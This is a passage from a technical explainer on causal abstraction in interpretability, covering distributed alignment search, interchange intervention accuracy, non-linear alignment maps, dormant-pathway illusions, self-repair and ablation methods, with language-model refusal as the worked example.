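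Implementation combines the two relations. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues define it relative to a class $\mathcal{C}$ of permitted translations:

$$\mathcal{L} \text{ implements } \mathcal{H} \iff \mathcal{H} \text{ is a constructive abstraction of } \tau(\mathcal{L}) \text{ for some } \tau \in \mathcal{C}.$$

If $\mathcal{C}$ is unrestricted, almost any network implements almost any causal model. Most research on language models permits only linear translations. The same paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found such representations in small recurrent networks.

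This definition is one of several closely related ones, and Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find no consensus on which suits which situation. They add a stronger one, which requires each rule of the simpler model, not only the result of each intervention, to correspond to an arrangement of parts of the network. For refusal, that would mean finding the parts that compute "harmful and not licensed", as well as a place where the answer appears. They leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction meet this standard.

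### Learning the rotation

We could see which rotation was needed in the two-neuron example, but in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, researchers have to search for it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which searches for the rotation by gradient descent. Earlier work had tested candidate groups of neurons one at a time.

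Let $a_b$ and $a_s$ be the activation vectors at some point in the network on the base and the source. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates them into new coordinates, of which the first $k$ are meant to hold the high-level variable. Let $D$ be a matrix that keeps those $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. The swap produces the vector

$$a' = Q^\top \big( D\,Q\,a_s + (I - D)\,Q\,a_b \big).$$

The method rotates both vectors, takes the first $k$ coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back. The network then finishes its run from $a'$.

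DAS uses the simpler model's predictions as training targets. If the base is harmless and the source is harmful and unlicensed, the refusal model predicts that the network will refuse after the swap. DAS adjusts $Q$ to reduce the cross-entropy between the predicted and actual outputs over many pairs of base and source. The goal is to find a rotation under which the network behaves as though the chosen coordinates were the gate.

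Researchers must also choose $k$. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training a separate rotation for each of several values of $k$ and keeping the best. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), instead learns $k$ along with the rotation, using a mask with values between 0 and 1 that determines how much of each rotated coordinate comes from the source. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method for any learnable invertible function, not just rotations, with extra coordinates for activity that does not affect behaviour.

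A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space has about 8.4 million free parameters, enough to fit chance patterns in the training pairs, so researchers test the learned rotation on pairs held out from training.

The best-known success is on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that implements this algorithm with a separate group of neurons for each check. When they trained a network on the task, they found no such groups, but the algorithm was a constructive abstraction of the network after a learned rotation of its activations.

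### Sixteen swaps

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) measures how well a proposed alignment does. It is the share of interchange interventions for which the network gives the output that the simpler model predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big\{\text{out}\big(\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))\big) = \text{out}\big(\text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\big\}\Big].$$

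The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the distribution from which the researcher draws the swaps. The refusal example shows that the score depends on $P$ as well as on the network.

The two inputs have four combinations, so there are 16 ordered pairs of base and source, including those in which the two are the same. When a researcher swaps the gate, the refusal model predicts a refusal whenever the source is harmful and unlicensed, whatever the base. It therefore predicts a refusal for four pairs and an answer for the other 12. We assume that the network behaves correctly when nobody intervenes, and compare some components that a researcher might mistake for the gate.

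A component that carries $G$ matches the prediction on all 16 pairs. Suppose another component carries only $h$, while later layers read $c$ from the base. Swapping it makes the network refuse when the source is harmful and the base has no licence. This disagrees with the prediction on the four pairs where the source is harmful and only one of the two inputs is licensed, so the component matches on 12 of 16 pairs, or 75 percent. For example, if the source is harmful but licensed and the base is harmless and unlicensed, the gate model predicts an answer, but the network combines the source's $h$ with the base's $c$ and refuses.

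Matching 12 of 16 pairs does not establish partial success. A component whose swap never yields a refusal, perhaps because it disrupts the rest of the computation, gets the same score, since the causal model predicts an answer on 12 pairs. A component whose swap has no effect leaves each base with its usual response and still matches 10.

| What the component carries | All 16 pairs | Refusal predicted (4) | Answer predicted (12) | Average of the two rates | No licence in either prompt (4) |
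|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate, $G$ | 16 | 4 | 12 | 100% | 4 |
| Harmfulness only, $h$ | 12 | 2 | 10 | 67% | 4 |
| Nothing: swap never yields refusal | 12 | 0 | 12 | 50% | 2 |
| Nothing: swap has no effect | 10 | 1 | 9 | 50% | 2 |

So an accuracy of 75 percent is not meaningful evidence here. A component whose swap prevents all refusals scores $1 - p$, where $p$ is the fraction of sources that should produce refusals. If only one source in ten were harmful and unlicensed, that component would score 90 percent. Computing accuracy separately for each predicted outcome and averaging the two removes this advantage. The component that carries $h$ then scores 67 percent, and both of the useless ones score 50 percent.

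The last column shows a problem that no method of averaging can fix. In four of the pairs, neither prompt has a licensing context, so $G$ and $h$ have the same value and both components match on all four. A researcher who used only plain harmful and harmless requests, as studies of refusal often do, would give a perfect score to a component that only detects harm, even with thousands of pairs. Only the four pairs with a harmful source and differing contexts separate the two hypotheses, because the gate matches on all of them and the harm detector on none.

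In the four pairs where base and source are the same prompt, the swap replaces the component's value with the same value, so nothing changes. Geiger and colleagues note that IIA on such pairs is just the network's ordinary behavioural accuracy. Including them raises the score without testing anything inside the network.

All 16 predictions can come true even if the network has not computed the gate at the swapped location. Suppose the swapped coordinates carry $h$ and $c$ separately, and the network combines them only in a later layer. Swapping both transfers everything the gate depends on, so every prediction still holds. The definition permits this because $\pi_G$ can merge the four combinations of $h$ and $c$ into two values. *Finding Alignments* reports a case in which DAS found a perfect alignment for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "animal"),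 but the representation broke down into parts that encoded the identity of each word. In the equality task, by contrast, the representation of "same" did not decompose into representations of the objects. Researchers should therefore try swapping parts of a candidate gate as well as the whole.

IIA must also be measured for every variable in the simpler model. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, only a perfect score for all of them means that every intervention has the same effect in the network and in the simpler model. Checking this exhaustively soon takes a lot of computation. With three possible shapes in each of four positions, the equality task has 81 inputs, which give 6,561 pairs for each intermediate variable and 531,441 combinations when an experimenter sets both variables from different sources. Natural-language prompts can't all be listed, so any score for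 refusal is an estimate from a sample.

### Scores below 100 percent

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and in a large language model it will nearly always fail somewhere. *Approximate abstraction* replaces the yes-or-no question with a number,

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\Big[\text{Sim}\big(\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big],$$

in which the researcher chooses three things: a measure of similarity $\text{Sim}$ between the two results, a distribution $P$ over interventions, and a statistic $\mathbb{S}$ that summarises the outcome. IIA is the special case in which similarity is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average. A graded measure, such as the difference between the scores for refusing and complying, would register effects that are too small to change the response. The attention head that Frank studied has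 so small an effect that it would probably look inert under IIA.

An average can hide which inputs an abstraction fails on. If an alignment for the gate scores 95 percent, the remaining 5 percent might be scattered at random or might include every request about one kind of weapon, and the difference matters to anyone relying on the gate. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's 2019 version of approximate abstraction uses the largest discrepancy instead of the average. Geiger and colleagues accept that safety may require perfect agreement on some inputs but not others. The theory leaves open what cutoff makes an abstraction good enough.

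A shortfall in the score may also have causes other than an error in the simpler model. The network may have a gate that DAS failed to find, or one spread over more components than the researcher swapped. The network may also misclassify some requests even without an intervention, which lowers the score for any alignment.

The component may instead implement a different variable perfectly. Suppose a component carries $h$ and scores 75 percent as a gate. In another causal model, with a variable $P = h$ and the rule $R = P \wedge \neg c$, swapping $P$ should combine the source's harmfulness with the base's context. Swapping this component does exactly that, so it matches all 16 predictions. The 75 percent is the share of these pairs on which the two causal models make the same prediction. A researcher who reports a low or middling score for one causal model learns more by scoring alternative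 models on the same swaps.

Suppose that a network follows the gate model except that it refuses licensed questions about one rare chemical. Strictly, it implements a gate whose rule includes that exception. Geiger and colleagues discuss a case of this form in their paper on computational explanation, and suggest that the simpler, slightly inaccurate model may still be the better explanation. It may predict new cases better, and it lets us describe the refusal as a mistake in which the network represented a licensed request as unlicensed. Under the model with the exception, the network follows its rule correctly, so the refusal is not a mistake. IIA alone cannot decide between these descriptions, because the model with the exception scores higher by a margin that depends on how many of the test pairs mention the chemical.

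## Can any network be matched to any causal model?

Researchers usually allow only linear translations between a network and a simpler causal model, but the definition of implementation does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this restriction and under five assumptions, a network implements every causal model that gives the right outputs for its task. A network that refuses exactly the right requests would then implement the gate model of refusal and every other causal model that refuses the same requests.

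The assumptions are fairly mild for a language model:

- The possible inputs form a countable set. This is true of text, because every prompt is a finite string of tokens.
- No layer loses information, so two different prompts never produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely have this property, if we ignore the rounding of numbers in a computer.
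- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it. This can fail in theory when the vocabulary is very large, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.
- The network is big enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly. No real model refuses perfectly, but a researcher could meet this condition by defining the task as whatever the model does.

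### How the proof works

For the gate model and a single layer, an alignment map $\phi$ turns the layer's activation into new coordinates. One part, $z_G$, is meant to hold the gate, and $z_\bot$ is the rest. A swap works as in distributed alignment search, except that $\phi^{-1}$ replaces the reverse rotation.

Prompts produce only countably many activations, but there are uncountably many real numbers, so we can choose $\phi$ to give every activation a different number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then works like a serial number for the prompt. $z_G$ determines the value of the gate, but only because it determines everything else about the prompt too.

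A swap between two different prompts combines the serial number of the source, $s$, with that of the base, $b$. No prompt produces this combination, so we are still free to decide what $\phi^{-1}$ does with it. The proof sends it to an activation $h^*$ that no prompt produces and that leads to the output the gate model predicts:

$$\phi^{-1}\big(z_G(s),\, z_\bot(b)\big) = h^*, \qquad \text{out}(h^*) = \text{out}\big(\text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{G \leftarrow G(s)})\big),$$

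where $\mathcal{H}$ runs on the base. There are uncountably many suitable activations and only countably many swaps, so the supply never runs out. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

Every swap now has the predicted effect, but mainly because the inverse map receives both serial numbers and looks up the right answer. The network only converts $h^*$ into a refusal or a reply. The same construction works for a causal model with no gate, or with five. A rotation cannot do this, because it applies one matrix to all activations and cannot treat each pair of prompts as a special case.

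### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The proof shows that such maps exist but not that they can be found, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. They repeated the distributed alignment search on the hierarchical equality task, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network that can represent non-linear maps. In a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons, accuracy with rotations fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons of objects are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the difference between layers disappeared. In an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80 percent.

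Their second task was indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The causal model has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters all reached 100 percent IIA under non-linear maps when their weights were random, including the two smallest, which do not learn the task even with full training. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage of the largest model's training, although that model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely.

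These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that perform the task. They also show that testing the map on held-out data, the usual precaution, is not enough. The test sentences did not appear in the training set, but the same names appeared in both sets. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on names absent from the map's training data, they could no longer find an alignment in the random network. In the trained network, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

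Learning did not always succeed. For one causal model of the equality task, which stores the first object, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small.

### Implementation without explanation

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem for the view that a physical system implements a computation whenever someone can map the system's successive states onto the computation's. That requirement is so weak that it makes implementation trivial. David Chalmers answered that a computation's state has several components, and that each must correspond to its own part of the system, with matching causal relations between the parts. Constructive abstraction already includes both conditions, so Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the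 old ones.

They accept this conclusion in the paper on computational explanation. If every translation counts, a network does implement every suitable causal model. They think an interventionist has little to object to, because the map specifies how to set each variable separately and the outputs always match the causal model's predictions. But implementing a causal model is not enough to make that model a good explanation. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than account for a fixed list of responses, and they may not be able to say exactly which inputs the task includes. For example, if a child solves the equality task with faces because she represents sameness, she should also solve it with arrows, provided she can distinguish up arrows from down arrows.

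Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps, as evidence that causal models can help in this way. After locating the variables a language model uses for a task, Huang and colleagues could better predict its behaviour on variants of the task where other prediction methods might fail. In one task, the model must say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it had matched the new input to a procedure it already used.

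Accepting this reply means conceding that the claim "this network implements a refusal gate" is almost uninformative unless the researcher also states which maps were allowed. An explanation must also do more than predict the effects of interventions, since the map in the proof can be used to predict all of them.

The reply does not fully remove one difficulty. The map in the proof covers every possible prompt, including those that nobody has tried, so it would pass any test of generalisation. However, researchers could not construct this map from a sample, because they would need to know in advance how the network responds to every prompt. A generalisation claim therefore needs a map that researchers learned from limited data and fixed beforehand, so how they found the map matters as much as how well it scores.

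The choice of new cases therefore matters when testing a claim about refusal. Suppose researchers learn a map for the gate from English requests about medicines, in which a stated profession justifies an answer. Rewording the same requests would be a weak test, because the map could have memorised the drugs and professions, as a map apparently memorised names in the random Pythia model. The new cases should change the drugs, the professions and anything else the map could have memorised. Researchers should also repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, scoring only the choice between a refusing and a complying first token. If the random copy does equally well, the map is probably responsible for the match.

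A failure on French requests would be harder to interpret, because the map may have overfitted the English requests or the model may use a different mechanism in French. Learning a new map from French requests and checking whether it finds the same coordinates would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Linear maps can also mislead

An obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues recommend when there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. A simple map may miss a variable that the network represents, a complex map may appear to find one that it doesn't, and there is no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity. Researchers who use probes had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and never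 settled it.

Linear maps can also mislead. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps sometimes achieved an IIA above the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear map finds a "parasitic" feature, one that links causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable the researcher wants to find. Its experiments found such features, and more expressive maps raised the risk. In one example, the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A search for the licensing variable in refusal might similarly connect the formality of a request to the decision to refuse.

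Finding a parasitic feature does not prove that the real variable is absent, since the network may store it non-linearly. *Parasite Features* therefore still recommends more expressive maps when simple ones fail, together with harder tasks. This advice is reasonable only with controls like those described above.

### Several explanations for one network

Even when each proposed explanation passes its tests, there may be too many of them. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks on a logical task that two causal models solve equally well. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ each record whether a pair of objects match, the two models compute

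$$(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad b \wedge (a \vee c).$$

These formulas always give the same answer, so a network's outputs cannot show which one it uses. With linear maps, the second formula scored higher, particularly in later layers, where the first scored close to 50 percent. Both scored almost perfectly with non-linear maps.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, found the same problem in exhaustive studies of very small networks. Several causal models could fit one network, and one causal model could fit several parts of it. Many incompatible circuits were both accurate and minimal, so a preference for simplicity would not have singled one out. Choosing a causal model does not determine its location in the network either, because there can be more than one alignment map between the two, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations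 Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. In interpretability, the paper argues, the deeper trouble is that the evidence often does not determine a single explanation. Let $q$ be a question about a network $\mathfrak{C}$, such as what it would output after a certain swap. If $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives and $D$ measures the error, the average error of the explanation is

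$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions. An explanation is *identifiable* if it alone has the lowest error. IIA is $1 - L_\mu$ when the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1.

More data of the same kind gives a better estimate of $L_\mu$, but breaking a tie between two explanations requires a different kind of test. For example, the gate and the harm detector tied at 100 percent when no prompt had a licensing context, and prompts with such a context separated them. Redundancy also causes ties. If either of two attention heads can trigger a refusal without the other, two circuits that each contain only one of the heads may both reproduce the model's refusals. The paper's advice in such cases is to report all the explanations that fit, or to find interventions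 that distinguish them.

It also recommends comparing each result with the same analysis of a network that lacks the proposed mechanism, such as one with random weights, one that is only partly trained, or one with a single block reset. Such comparisons can take little compute, since with 20 randomised networks the smallest possible p-value is already 1/21, just under 0.05. The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is still a weak test. If training had produced either a gate or a harm detector, but not both, this test would not show which one.

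### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often treat a good score as if it established a cause. A score such as IIA measures what happened under an intervention. To conclude that a particular mechanism was responsible, researchers must also assume, for instance, that the search found a genuine alignment and not an artefact of optimisation.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part, including *Finding Alignments* and *Interpretability at Scale*, and four did not state them. Five papers used a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more partly did so. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished them. But one person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the audit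 cannot show how common the problem is.

A second audit covered 30 papers, but it adds less than its size suggests because the two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They again found no section on assumptions, but they could rarely have told from this material whether a paper had one. They counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

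Lin and Liu's proposed remedy does not depend on these counts. They want researchers who make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. A researcher studying a refusal gate could state the assumption that the alignment map did not create the match, test it on a randomised copy of the model, and agree in advance to withdraw the claim that the model implements the gate if the copy scored equally well.

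## When does an intervention misrepresent what the model normally does?

Comparing a model with a randomised copy can show that an alignment map itself created the match, but the comparison helps less when an intervention's effect is real but unrepresentative of the model's normal behaviour. In a trained network, an intervention may change the output as a researcher predicted, but through activity that never occurs without the intervention. It may also change the output very little because other components compensate for what was removed.

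### States the model never produces

Suppose the activations for one class of prompts, such as harmful requests, fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. A researcher takes a source activation $c + u$ and a target activation $c + v$ from the disc, and builds a patched state from the first coordinate of the source and the second coordinate of the target. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that the patched state lies outside the disc whenever

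$$u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2.$$

Let $r = 1$ and put the centre at the origin. The source $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the target $(0.2, 0.9)$ have lengths of about 0.91 and 0.92, so both lie inside the disc. The patched point $(0.9, 0.9)$ has length 1.27, so it lies outside. In the worst case, a patched point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, 41 percent farther out than the edge. The paper extends the result to every shape except a box with its sides along the axes. A learned rotation would not help with the disc, because a rotated disc is still a disc.

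The same paper tested three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. All three moved the activations further from their natural distribution than natural samples were from each other. Swapping a head's whole output, as *From Detection to Refusal* did, avoids this at the head, because the model produced that value on some prompt. But the rest of the model keeps its values from the base prompt, so the combination may still be new.

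Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$ and $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ changes nothing the layer computes. A model might also use only the sign of some coordinate. Raising that coordinate from 0.5 to 3 could then leave the model's response unchanged, even if the model never produces the resulting state.

Other divergence activates what the paper calls hidden pathways. The paper's example is a small network that sorts four inputs into classes A and B. One unit computes $\max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$. The sum inside is 0 for both class-A inputs and $-1$ and $-2$ for the class-B inputs, so the unit is never active. The researchers then add the difference between the class means to the first class-B input, the usual way to construct and apply a refusal direction. This raises the sum to 0.5, and this unit alone switches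 the network's answer to A. The added vector controls the answer, but the network never uses that unit to recognise class A.

This experiment breaks none of Woodward's conditions if $X$ is the activation vector. But if $X$ is the concept the vector is supposed to carry, the experiment breaks the condition against bypass routes, because the effect reaches the output through a unit that doesn't help represent the concept.

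### Detecting the wrong mechanism

In a trained model, nobody knows which interventions succeeded for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding hidden pathways of their own to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each added unit computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\, u^\top x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later feed-forward layer and $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u^\top x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. When an intervention does activate the unit, it pushes the output towards one answer or another.

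Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, in which the model chose between singular and plural verbs or between "he" and "she". They repeated each run with the added pathways switched off. If a successful intervention then failed, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

They scored detectors by the probability that a wrong-mechanism success receives a higher score than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. The obvious detector measures how far the altered activation is from its nearest natural neighbour. Their own detector forces later neurons back into the range they occupy in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves the later activations towards combinations that occur naturally.

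| Detector | Some neurons leave their natural range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Forcing later neurons into range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Restoring natural combinations, then forcing into range | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distance between edited and natural activations was often worse than guessing at identifying interventions that misrepresent the model. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success may need a larger change. A refusal study therefore doesn't address the problem if it reports only how close its edited activations are to natural ones.

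The high scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because those pathways produce exactly the kind of activity the detector removes. No detector worked reliably on the harder test in the second column. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, all three detectors in the table did worse than guessing.

### The dormant-pathway dispute

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a hidden pathway that a search for a subspace is especially likely to find. A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity are *disconnected*, meaning they have no effect on what the layer writes. Activity in those dimensions can still differ between prompts. A *dormant* direction could change the output, but its value hardly varies between prompts.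 Patching along the sum of a disconnected direction and a dormant one transfers the difference between prompts from the first to the second.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and computes

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3,$$

so the output equals the input. The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Let the base be 1 and the source be 5. Patching the third coordinate gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The results are identical, though the second patch never touches the coordinate that normally carries the signal.

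Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of naming the person who receives an object. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names, first in a feed-forward layer that earlier research had found unimportant and then in the residual stream. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 percent eliminates the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

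| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Everything at that location | −8 | 123.6 |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction held up much better. (Its "disconnected part" is the part that three attention heads known to select the name cannot read.)

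Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activity nearly always extends into dimensions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. When they apply the test to the toy network's third coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct answer, removing the disconnected part leaves only 20 percent of the effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

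This objection is partly right. Rescaling the remaining part to unit length restores the whole effect, because what remains is the only direction the output depends on. Wu and colleagues do not rescale it, and they wrongly expect rescaling to make the result worse. But rescaling also restores the whole effect of the supposedly illusory direction. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. Either way, the test cannot pick out the correct direction in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden coordinates exchanges the roles of the two directions. They think it is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

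Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2, where the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. They take this to mean that the method found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that removes nearly half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues' objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts, with no separate test set, and may only produce one particular answer.

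Both sides accept the algebra and expect the geometry to be common, but they disagree about what $X$ is. If $X$ is the order of the names, a patch that works through a dormant direction violates the bypass condition. If $X$ is the learned direction, the patch is a legitimate intervention and shows something about the network. A claim that a direction *controls* refusal can hold under the second reading, but a mediation claim requires the first.

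It is also unclear how often this happens in unmodified models. When Liu and Chen trained an alignment search on models with added pathways that push neurons out of range, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task went mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural downstream activity cut that share to under 5 percent. These results show that the search uses such pathways when they exist. In the unmodified models, standard interventions almost never relied on out-of-range neurons. But when the researchers barred the search from the most important directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of its relatively few successes on verbs relied on them. Their check had caught at most 2.6 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when every neuron stayed in range, so it provides almost no evidence about pathways of that kind.

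A simpler check compares the effect of patching the learned direction with the effect of patching the entire state at the same location, which requires no learning. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of a state's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole state. In the toy network, the sum is exact. The third coordinate and the illusory direction each raise the output by 4, and the remaining direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, lowers it by 4, for a total of 4, which matches the effect of the whole state.

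Replacing a part can therefore have a larger effect than replacing the whole only if the rest counteracts it. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the usual training objective for distributed alignment search favours such parts, because it keeps rewarding a larger effect. In a small Qwen model given movie reviews, intervening on a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess effect.

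This comparison can indicate a possible problem but can't establish whether there is one. The illusory direction in the toy network has no excess, while the better-supported direction in GPT-2's residual stream does (140.7 against 123.6).

### When other components compensate

The opposite error is to dismiss a component because removing it has little effect. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when an experimenter ablates one part of a language model, later parts can become active and partly compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same when ablating single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, though the repair was incomplete and varied between prompts. Layer normalisation caused some of the repair, because removing a head's output can shrink the residual stream, and the rescaling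 then enlarges what remains.

Suppose a head contributes 6 points to a refusal score of 10. When a researcher ablates it, a backup head that normally contributes nothing adds 4. The score falls only to 8, so the ablated head appears to contribute only 2 points. Holding the backup head at its normal value during the ablation would reveal the full 6. Ablating both heads would too, even though ablating the backup head alone has no effect. Frank's figure of about 1 percent could understate a head's contribution for the same reason, although the swap does not show whether any compensation took place.

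Self-repair doesn't violate any of Woodward's conditions. The backup head changes because the first head is missing, so it is on the path from the intervention to the outcome, which the fourth condition permits. The ablation correctly shows what would happen without the first head, but it is a mistake to treat this as a measure of what that head does when it is present. Redundant refusal features can cause the same mistake without any repair, if the second feature was already active before the first was ablated.

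### Zero, mean or another prompt's value

The size of an ablation's effect also depends on what replaces the component's value. The three usual replacements all satisfy Woodward's first condition, because none of them depends on the prompt under test, but each gives a different comparison with the normal value.

*Zero ablation* removes a head's constant output along with any information the head carries. If a head adds 5 to some coordinate on every prompt, the 5 carries no information about whether a request is harmful, but later layers may rely on it. Setting it to zero could disrupt refusals and much else. Mean ablation and resampling would both leave the 5 in place and correctly show no effect.

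*Mean ablation* can create a state that never normally occurs. In the four-input network described earlier, a positive score means class A, and the two class-A inputs score 0.25 and 0.5, but the average of these inputs scores 0. Replacing either input with that average would remove the decision, even though the average contains everything the two inputs have in common. Similarly, if a model refuses weapons requests and fraud requests through different units, the average of the two could fail to activate either set of units.

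*Resampling ablation* replaces the component's value with its value on another prompt and averages the results over many such prompts. Each replacement is a value the model has produced, though it may not fit the rest of the state. The result depends on which prompts the researcher draws from. If half of them are harmful, half of the replacements restore the component's response to harm, and the measured effect may be about half as large as it would be with only harmless prompts. Harmless prompts are therefore better for testing what a head's response to harm contributes.

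### Side effects on harmless requests

An intervention can work through the expected component and still do more than a researcher intended. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured this for four methods that steer a model towards refusing. (They call this "activation patching", but it is steering, not interchange.) For each harmful request that a model had answered, they tested 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts shared the request's structure, and five shared its key words. An automatic classifier identified the refusals, and it agreed with human reviewers on 92.6 percent of a sample.

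One method adds a refusal direction only when the prompt's activations match a chosen pattern. It reduced the share of harmless prompts similar to the targeted ones that Llama 8B did not refuse from 97.1 to 70.8 percent. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points, so a general test of ability can miss damage close to the behaviour under study. A method that adds the direction on every prompt reduced Gemma 4B's share from 98.8 to 28.4 percent.

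A control claim predicts that adding a refusal direction will make the model refuse a harmless request. Such side effects count against the more specific claim that the edit acts on the model's recognition of a particular harm. A third method made Llama 8B refuse few harmless prompts that shared the harmful words but many that shared the request's structure. An edit that responds to structure can produce refusal without involving harm, which again violates the bypass condition. Comparing the prompts that a selective method steered with those it left alone would also violate Woodward's third condition.

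### Controls for a refusal study

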